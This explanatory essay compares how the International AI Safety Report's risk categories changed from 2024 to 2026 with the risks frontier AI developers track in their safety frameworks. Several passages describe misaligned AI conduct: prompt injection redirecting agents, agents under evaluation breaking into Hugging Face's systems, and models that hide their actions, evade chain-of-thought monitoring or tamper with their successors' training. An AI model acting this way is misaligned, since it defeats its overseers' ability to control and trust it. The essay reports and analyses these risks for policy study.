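# The International AI Safety Report and the risks that AI developers choose to track

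## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it groups risks

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and agents. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. All three sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The companies that build the most capable models publish shorter lists in frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Much of the difference between the Report's list and the companies' lists comes from the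 different purposes of the documents.

### Who writes the Report and who has the last word

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's founding statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the report to summarising existing research and identifying priorities for further research, without making policy or regulatory recommendations.

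The number of contributing experts has grown from 75 in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) to 96 in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and more than 100 in the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These totals include advisers. The writing team has a little over 30 members, including lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. They come mostly from universities, research institutes and policy organisations, and none lists a frontier model developer as an affiliation. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the Report has a suitable long-term international home.

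Governments take part by nominating members of an Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated the panel for the 2025 edition. The 2026 list has the same three organisations but 29 countries. It omits the United States, which had nominated an official of its Department of Commerce for both earlier editions. The panel only advises, and its members gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 text, according to Bengio and colleagues.

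The report goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the sections. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, a group of senior academic advisers, civil society organisations, and companies, including several AI developers. The writers take up this feedback "where appropriate", so they decide what to use.

The Chair has the final say in disagreements with the panel. The rules for the first report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to its wording. The Chair and the secretariat first had to seek consensus on the panel. Members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, and the interim edition has a section headed "Differing views". Those rules formally covered only the interim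 edition and the one that followed it, but the UK government's notice on the panel, updated in July 2025, presents the same principles for the second report. The 2026 edition describes the arrangement slightly differently, with a writing team that "jointly had full discretion" under the Chair's leadership and a Chair who keeps ultimate responsibility. Under both descriptions, a government can comment on a passage but cannot veto it. This independence also means that the text commits nobody, and its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any contributor or any government that supported it.

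### Three routes to harm

Malicious use covers harm that people cause deliberately with AI, such as cloning the voice of an executive or a family member to trick a victim into transferring money. Malfunctions occur when AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, as when a chatbot invents a court precedent and a lawyer cites it in a brief. This group also includes loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and include effects on the labour market. Several studies that Bengio and colleagues review found that since late 2022, employment has fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it has held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations.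 Other research, from the United States and Denmark, found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment.

The International AI Safety Report groups risks by whether the harm comes from malicious intent, failure or wide deployment, rather than by severity or sector. A hospital could face all three. Criminals might use a model to write malware that locks its records, a model might give a doctor wrong advice about a dose, and the whole staff might come to rely on a tool that works well and slowly lose the skill to manage without it. In the last case, the harm comes without malice or malfunction, from many people using AI more or less as its makers intended, so it is hard to say who should have acted differently.

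The International AI Safety Report describes its risk categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Prompt injection, for example, has features of both malicious use and malfunction. An attacker hides instructions in a website or database, and an AI agent reads them during an ordinary task and then acts against its user's wishes. This resembles malicious use because the attacker acts deliberately, but it is also a malfunction because the attack works only when the agent fails to distinguish its user's instructions from other text. The 2026 edition describes prompt injection in its section on reliability, under malfunctions, and refers readers to the section on cyberattacks, under malicious use, for more on AI systems as targets.

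Loss of control crosses a different boundary, since it can be a malfunction or a systemic risk depending on how it happens. In its active form, an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, which the 2026 edition treats as a malfunction. In its passive form, people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. The report discusses this form partly under risks to human autonomy, which it groups with the systemic risks.

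### Misuse, accidents and structure

A similar threefold division existed well before the Report. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published in February 2019, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed that people in the field usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They proposed adding a structural perspective to examine how technology changes people's environment and incentives.

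Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped bring on a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. The example suggests a test for structural risk, which is whether the danger would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. The risk of misuse or an accident drops considerably if, for example, a criminal loses access or an engineer takes more care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than what set the snow moving.

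AI and structures affect each other. If AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, for example, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The fighting that followed need not involve any AI. Structures can also produce what looks like an ordinary AI accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when their new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

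The Report's first two groups closely match misuse and accidents. The third strongly resembles structure but matches it less exactly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopolistic markets, the displacement of labour and the erosion of privacy among their structural harms, and the 2024 and 2025 editions list all three under systemic risks. The Report's scheme may come from this article or from later work related to it, but the differences between the two schemes matter more than the origin.

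They differ on what defines the third group. The Report calls a risk systemic when it arises from very wide use of AI. A structural risk works through incentives and institutions, so no single misuse or fault accounts for it. Job losses from general adoption are both systemic and structural. The submarine case is structural but hardly systemic, because a handful of military users would be enough to cause it. A risk can also be systemic but not structural. If thousands of organisations rely on one flawed model, the harm spreads because the model is widely deployed, but an engineer could trace the harm to a single fault and fix it. The 2026 edition treats competition that rewards speed over safety, the kind of pressure behind the Uber crash, as an obstacle to managing risk well. It covers this in its chapter on risk management and does not list it among the risks.

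Some writers doubt that intent divides the cases cleanly. In a comment on the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed catastrophes caused by negligence between accident and misuse, because nobody intends them but somebody should have prevented them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling something an "accident" need not excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought the word "structural" was more likely to suggest that no particular person or organisation was at fault. This is a looser use of the word than in 2019, when it described the conditions that explained why Uber's engineers made a dangerous choice. But many people probably understand it as Shah does, and a company is unlikely to feel responsible for managing a risk that seems to be no one's fault.

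"Systemic risk" has a second meaning in European law. According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, the EU AI Act applies the term to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", however that harm comes about. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the Report would class this as a risk of malicious use, while the Act would class it as a systemic risk. A developer that promises to assess "systemic risks" under European rules may therefore mean weapons and cyberattacks rather than effects on the labour market.

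### What a place in the Report means

Bengio and colleagues wrote the Report for policymakers, who they say face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The Report summarizes what researchers know and do not know, but does not give advice. Its chapter on risks is not exhaustive, and a risk's inclusion "does not necessarily imply" that the risk is likely or severe or that it calls for policy action. The analysis draws on evidence published before December 2025.

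A harm's absence from the list means even less, because the writers may have left that harm to others. They narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report in July 2026. Its seven domains, as listed in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), include human rights, democracy, culture and child safety.

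### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier safety frameworks differ from the Report mainly in that developers write them to bind their own conduct. The first appeared in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one, and 12 companies published or updated theirs during 2025.

The basic device is the if-then commitment. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if the developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then it will put in place tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The "if" is a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. To set and apply a threshold, the developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and which ability would make the difference, then devises tests for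 that ability and runs them on each new model. Many frameworks also call for reassessing the remaining risk once the safeguards are in place. Because the trigger is the model's ability, safeguards can apply before anyone has been hurt. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

A risk is a tracked category if a framework commits the developer both to testing or assessing it and to responding once it reaches a set level. OpenAI's framework, in the version current in late 2025, had three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each had two levels. A model that reached "High" could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and required safeguards and security controls. One that reached "Critical" could open unprecedented new pathways,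 and OpenAI committed to halt further development until its protections met a matching standard. Anthropic's framework of the same period listed cyber operations as "under assessment", which was not a tracked category because the company was still gathering evidence and had set no level that would oblige it to act.

It is uncertain how firmly developers will hold to these commitments. Most describe their thresholds in words, though xAI and the start-up Magic tied theirs to scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability. Few set explicit limits on the probability of harm, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have seldom checked whether companies comply, because most of the frameworks are new, information is scarce and no standard audit exists. The EU AI Act and its code of practice have begun to give the frameworks some legal backing, as has California's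 2025 law SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for them.

Most developers apply these methods to much the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and highly autonomous models. The Report classes the first two as malicious use and the third as a step towards loss of control.

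## How the report's list of systemic risks changed from 2024 to 2026

Every edition of the Report sorts risks into three groups, but the third, systemic risks, has shrunk. Bengio's 2024 interim edition had six systemic risks, and his first full edition, in 2025, kept all six with small changes of wording. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has two. One of these, human autonomy, is a new heading, so five of the original six headings are gone. The 2026 edition also drops the heading for bias, which earlier editions placed among the malfunctions. The table shows the headings of the three risk chapters side by side.

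| Group | 2024 interim edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
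| Malicious use | Dual use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market |
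| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI research and development divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | No section |
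| Systemic risks | No section | No section | Human autonomy |
| Outside the groups | Cross-cutting technical and societal risk factors | Effect of open-weight models on risks | No section |

The first two columns match almost line for line. "Dual use science" became the more specific biological and chemical attacks. The "global AI divide" became a divide in research and development, which shifts attention from who can use the technology to who can build it. The interim edition's risk chapter ended with cross-cutting factors. The 2025 edition put similar headings in its chapter on risk management and ended its risk chapter with a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By 2026, open-weight models had moved to risk management too.

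The 2026 report made a much deeper cut. Going by the page numbers in the contents lists, systemic risks filled about 39 of the 87 pages on the three groups of risks in 2025 and about 12 of 51 in 2026. The longest of the six systemic sections in 2025 was on the environment, at about 11 pages, two more than the section on labour markets. Malicious use kept all four of its sections, and its share of the pages rose from under a third to about half.

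Some of the dropped material remains as background on the technology and its spread. Bengio and colleagues still report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also note that models do worse in languages less common in their training data. But the report no longer has a section assessing the divide between countries as a risk.

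Because the Report's list is shorter, it also looks more like the developers' lists than it did, even if no company has changed its framework. The three dangers that most developers track correspond roughly to three of the Report's headings, out of 13 risks in 2025 and eight in 2026.

### Why the writers narrowed the scope

Between the two full editions, Bengio's team published two shorter Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered advances in capabilities and what they imply for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both subjects fall within the scope of the second full edition.

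In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that the team limited the report to "emerging risks" after "extensive consultation", but he does not say who was consulted or what they advised. He thinks that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, such as the UN panel's. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues add that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

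They also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. The Declaration singled out safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. It also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, which the writers now leave mostly to others. A footnote says the new edition no longer addresses topics such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It doesn't mention the research divide or market concentration, which also lost their sections. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "concentration of power" among the impacts that the edition reviews, although its risk chapter has no section on the subject.

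The 2026 edition's focus on emerging risks does not fully explain which systemic risks it kept from the old list. Labour market effects fit because they grow with what models can do. But market concentration, which was dropped, also arises at the frontier. The 2026 edition estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. The same heavy use of computing power causes much of AI's environmental impact, which was also dropped. Nor were subjects chosen only because the evidence on them was thin, since the report kept AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on both as robust.

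The wish to divide the work with other bodies probably explains more of the change. If so, the International AI Safety Report dropped several subjects because its writers expected others to cover them, and how good that decision looks depends on whether anyone has.

### How far the UN panel has taken up the dropped subjects

The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and it had not published a report when the Report's second edition appeared in February 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and may not deal with military uses of AI. The panel and the Report have the same chair and several other people in common. Among the UN panel's members, Hoda Heidari helped write the Report's first two editions, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the Report's advisory panel for both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf have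 been senior advisers to the Report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report in July. It has seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in research, health care, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, democracy and the supply of information
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
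- governance and reliability

The panel covers benefits as well as risks in fewer than 50 pages before the references, so most subjects get a few short paragraphs. At the launch, co-chair Bengio stressed deceptive AI behaviour and the possibility of catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua, while his co-chair, Maria Ressa, warned that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

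Of the dropped subjects, the panel covers the divide between countries most fully. It argues that countries differ in their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as in their access to it, which is close to the 2025 edition's idea of a research and development divide. It cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also discusses language at length. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

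Part of the global divide directly affects risks that the Report kept. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A safeguard against malicious use may therefore pass every test in English and still fail in Swahili, which an analyst who studies misuse and the global divide separately could easily overlook.

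The panel's report also has a separate section on market concentration. The panel writes much more about the power of a few firms and countries than about single points of failure, which the Report's old heading paired with market concentration.

Privacy and bias return as human rights issues. On privacy, the panel focuses on surveillance. AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and its need for data encourages them to collect more. The panel is also concerned about companion chatbots, because users tell them intimate things. It treats bias as a threat to the right to non-discrimination, especially for women, children and racial minorities. It cites growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems contribute to discrimination, but says little about how developers might measure or reduce the problem. The 2025 edition gave bias about eight pages.

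The panel gives less space to the environment, with one paragraph and a short entry among the evidence gaps. It lists rising demand for energy and water, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and pressure on critical minerals, but gives no figures for them. These effects are hard to quantify partly because no standard exists for measuring and reporting them across the life of an AI system. The panel named the environment as a possible subject for one of its thematic briefs, shorter papers that it issues between annual reports.

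Copyright gets almost no coverage elsewhere. The panel says legal clarity on copyrighted training data would help countries attract investment. It also asks how laws on copyright, liability, competition and safety will adapt to models that change every week. Both passages leave out the possible harm to writers and artists whose work developers use.

The first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about loss of control, a subject that the Report had kept. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were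 present in the Hugging Face incident, outside the laboratory.

The panel's immediate lesson is that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity, but its more serious concern is that agents trained with today's methods can come to pursue their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. Better security would not solve that problem, because future agents may understand the safeguards around them and plan ways past them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

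In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. The contrast is partly due to different definitions of "loss of control". The Report reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applies it whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, so a failure that they later reverse could qualify. Even so, a real incident on this scale is evidence that was not available when the Report was written.

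The panel had promised briefs on pressing issues as they arose, and the break-in was plainly one. But the choice suggests a problem with leaving the broader subjects to the UN. A dramatic event at the frontier can distract a panel with a wide remit as easily as a specialist one, delaying work on slower harms. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

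### Dobbe's critique and the case for a narrower report

Within about a week of the 2025 edition's publication, Dobbe (2025) objected in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report listed risks without discussing how complete the lists were or explaining how the risks were chosen. This criticism applies with more force to the 2026 edition, although that edition partly answers it by stating a focus and giving reasons for it. The 2026 edition does not describe its consultation, so an outsider still cannot tell who argued for keeping labour markets on the list or for dropping the environment.

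Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, writes from the perspective of system safety. This engineering discipline manages hazards across a whole system, including managers, operators and regulators as well as machinery and software. The 2025 edition dealt mainly with technical ways of reducing risk, and Dobbe argues that this focus confuses safety with the reliability of a model. Suppose a model gives correct advice on doses, but a hospital has so few nurses that nobody checks whether the patient's recorded weight is right. The patient may be harmed even though the model worked as designed, and an engineer who tests only the model will not find the hazard.

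Dobbe argues that people can design safety only into a whole system, never into an AI model alone, and he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That is probably too strong, because some properties of a model, such as a tendency to help with weapons, matter almost wherever people use it. His argument is more persuasive for the systemic risks, which depend heavily on the institutions that adopt AI.

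The 2026 edition is somewhat closer to Dobbe's view of safety. The 2025 chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" is now called "Risk management" and includes sections on institutional challenges and on building societal resilience. Shalaleh Rismani, one of the new edition's core writers, has published with Dobbe on hazard analysis, and Dobbe is listed among the informal reviewers. It is unclear whether the critique prompted any of these changes.

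The 2026 edition is narrower because it drops the sections on the environment and the global divide. Dobbe had credited the 2025 edition with a breadth that reflected several "planetary crises", including ecological damage and deepening inequality. The dropped sections were the closest to those two concerns.

A report with a narrower scope can be more rigorous. A team of just over 30 writers cannot easily keep up with copyright law and the energy use of data centres as well as biological weapons and the behaviour of AI agents. The 2026 edition added capability forecasts, which the writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and scenarios from the OECD.

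The remaining sections did not get longer overall, however. The seven subjects with a section in both editions filled about 49 pages in 2025 and about 44 in 2026. Manipulation and reliability gained a page or two each, but labour markets went from about nine pages to five, and loss of control from about ten to eight. These counts are only a rough guide because the two editions have different layouts, and a shorter section can be more careful. But the forecasts and scenarios concern what AI will be able to do, and the writers could have added them without dropping any risks. The better argument for dropping risks is that the team had limited time and expertise, and it holds only while another body does the work the team gave up. The UN panel has made a serious start on the global divide but has barely begun on copyright.

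## Whether developers' frameworks cite the report or cover its risks

The Report's shorter list overlaps more with the developers' lists, but this does not show that developers took anything from the Report. A developer may add a category because of the Report without saying so, or it may cover the same danger for its own reasons, perhaps because its staff read the same research as the Report's writers. Anyone can check whether a framework cites the Report or covers its risks. It is harder to establish whether the Report influenced a developer's choice of categories, because few companies explain those choices.

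### What Anthropic and OpenAI cite

Two frameworks in force in 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, do not mention the Report, either by its current title or by that of the interim edition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's main framework, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy cites few outside sources, so its references give little sign of what its writers read. It uses a security level from RAND, a research organisation, as a rough standard for protecting Anthropic's models from theft. It also mentions California's SB 53 to explain that it does not use "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense.

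OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more informative because it lists OpenAI's influences. These include ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the new safety laws. OpenAI also credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. To identify risks, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on feedback from academics, independent experts, governments and industry bodies. OpenAI does not name the Report, though it would fit on that list.

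Two documents are a small sample. Other developers' frameworks may cite the Report, as may the system cards that companies publish with new models. The Report may also have influenced documents that don't cite it. Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition, so some of their staff presumably know it well.

OpenAI now has two frameworks, and the difference between them suggests where risk categories come from. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach and its three tracked categories. Its governance framework, published in May 2026 to explain how OpenAI complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, has four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It calls these "systemic risks", a term it uses for both systemic risks in the EU sense and what California's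 law calls catastrophic risks. The term includes any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI (2026) still describes the older document as the foundation of its approach. The company therefore names manipulation and loss of control as categories when it writes for regulators, but not when it sets out its own priorities. The law is more likely than the Report to explain this difference.

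### Which of the Report's risks the frameworks cover

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks of 12 developers, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes a similar comparison. The table below combines the two and adds OpenAI's governance framework. Both comparisons used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the table uses version 3.4 because the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The entries for the other ten developers show their frameworks as of December 2025. The last column gives each developer's own name for loss of control, or for an ability that could lead to it.

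| Framework | Biological and chemical risks | Cyberattacks | Influence and manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Yes | Yes | No | AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Yes | No | No | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated R&D |
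| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment; machine learning R&D |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Automated AI R&D |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced autonomy, including AI R&D |
| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
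| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | Malware only | No | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of control |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Biological only | Yes | No | Autonomous replication and adaptation; automated AI R&D |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | As an example of misuse | Not named | No | Loss of control |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological only | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

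Every developer except Cohere names biological or chemical weapons in its framework, and nine of the 12 name cyberattacks as a separate risk. The two comparisons differ on G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Bengio and colleagues list a third risk for G42, "autonomous operation and advanced manipulation", which METR leaves out. METR quotes a passage in which G42 calls biological threats and offensive cybersecurity an initial list of the capabilities it will monitor, so G42 may discuss the third risk in its framework without setting a threshold for it.

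Anthropic's rewritten policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise such a project would otherwise need. The new thresholds omit radiological and nuclear weapons, which version 2.2 covered. Version 2.2 also listed cyber operations as under assessment, but version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks.

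OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. Given the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with no human directing the steps. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards.

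A model with the same skill would not trigger anything specific to cyberattacks in Anthropic's policy. The company limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and says that it handles other concerns through its usage policy, its research on societal impacts and separate documents for legal compliance. The table therefore shows which dangers can trigger a response under each framework, but not all the risks a company works on.

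The entries will also become outdated. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, although it still used the framework to classify Astra in September.

Four of the Report's eight headings have no column in the table because the frameworks barely cover them. Cohere partly covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, since its examples of malicious use include child sexual exploitation. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, such as non-consensual intimate imagery and unlawful surveillance. The frameworks cover reliability almost as little. No framework in the table has a category for either of the 2026 edition's systemic risks, the labour market and human autonomy.

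The closest exception is Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development. The company worries about AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, partly because rapid progress there could upset the global balance of power. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk, since the danger would come from how states respond to one another. But the threshold still depends on what the model can do, and for now Anthropic tests only whether models can do AI research.

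### Loss of control under several names

Eight of the 12 developers, or nine with G42, cover loss of control or something that could lead to it, but the names in the last column of the table describe different things. Autonomous replication, in METR's description, means that a model can copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep running. Misalignment concerns a model's aims, and METR's example is a model that appears to share its developer's objectives while someone is watching but secretly pursues others. Automated AI research is an ability with good uses, and its danger is mostly indirect. Anthropic argues that it could speed up AI progress so much that every other threat on its list would develop very quickly.

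Amazon's framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have only the last of these, a threshold for research ability. A model that was mediocre at research but good at evading its overseers might cross neither company's threshold, so it is generous to count these two frameworks as covering loss of control.

Even automated research is hard to turn into a threshold, and Anthropic says its own "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic will consider the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means achieving two years' progress in one. If developers normally increase the effective scale of their models ninefold in a year, through more computing power and better algorithms, they would have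 to increase it 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision established that it would not count if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress constant, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems differs in that it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. The model must have some capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on its own, and people must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The Report also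 covers heavy reliance on AI, as a risk to human autonomy, but that risk doesn't require a model to exploit the reliance.

A developer may use the Report's term but mean something different by it. OpenAI defines loss of control in the governance framework as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If an AI agent stole money from a bank account and its operators shut it down the same afternoon, that would count as loss of control under OpenAI's definition but not under the Report's, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI's list of crimes reads like a statute, which fits the framework's purpose of meeting legal requirements.

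OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers. A model in the first tier can complete complex multi-step tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations when prompted to. A model in the second matches experts on long projects and can reliably evade many kinds of testing, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A model in the third outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and no monitoring can reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Developers that list the same risk can therefore differ widely in how far they have worked out their responses to it.

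### Why no framework tracks general unreliability

None of the frameworks in the table tracks general unreliability, the tendency of a model to invent facts, give bad advice or fail at ordinary tasks. Cohere's comes closest, with a category for harm in normal use that includes insecure code. NVIDIA's category of unlawful discrimination corresponds to bias, which the report's 2026 edition dropped.

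The frameworks probably leave out unreliability partly because most of them deal only with catastrophes, and a wrong answer usually harms one person or one organisation. Their use of capability thresholds also makes it difficult to include. The thresholds are designed to detect dangerous abilities, and unreliability is often a lack of ability, so a model can tell a doctor the wrong dose without crossing any of them.

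In some frameworks, greater reliability counts as a sign of danger. OpenAI's first tier for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks", and its second describes one that can reliably evade detection. This suits the risks OpenAI has in mind, because a model that keeps making mistakes is less useful to a terrorist and less able to escape its overseers. The Report considers reliability from the point of view of ordinary users, who suffer when a model fails. A developer that wanted to track unreliability would need a minimum standard of performance for each important use, and a response if the model fell below it. Developers may well have such standards in ordinary product testing, but their frameworks set upper limits on dangerous abilities.

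### What the dates show about influence

The earliest frameworks are older than the Report. Anthropic (2026) dates its first policy to 19 September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which already had "tracked risk categories". The interim edition of the Report appeared in May 2024, so it cannot have shaped either company's original categories.

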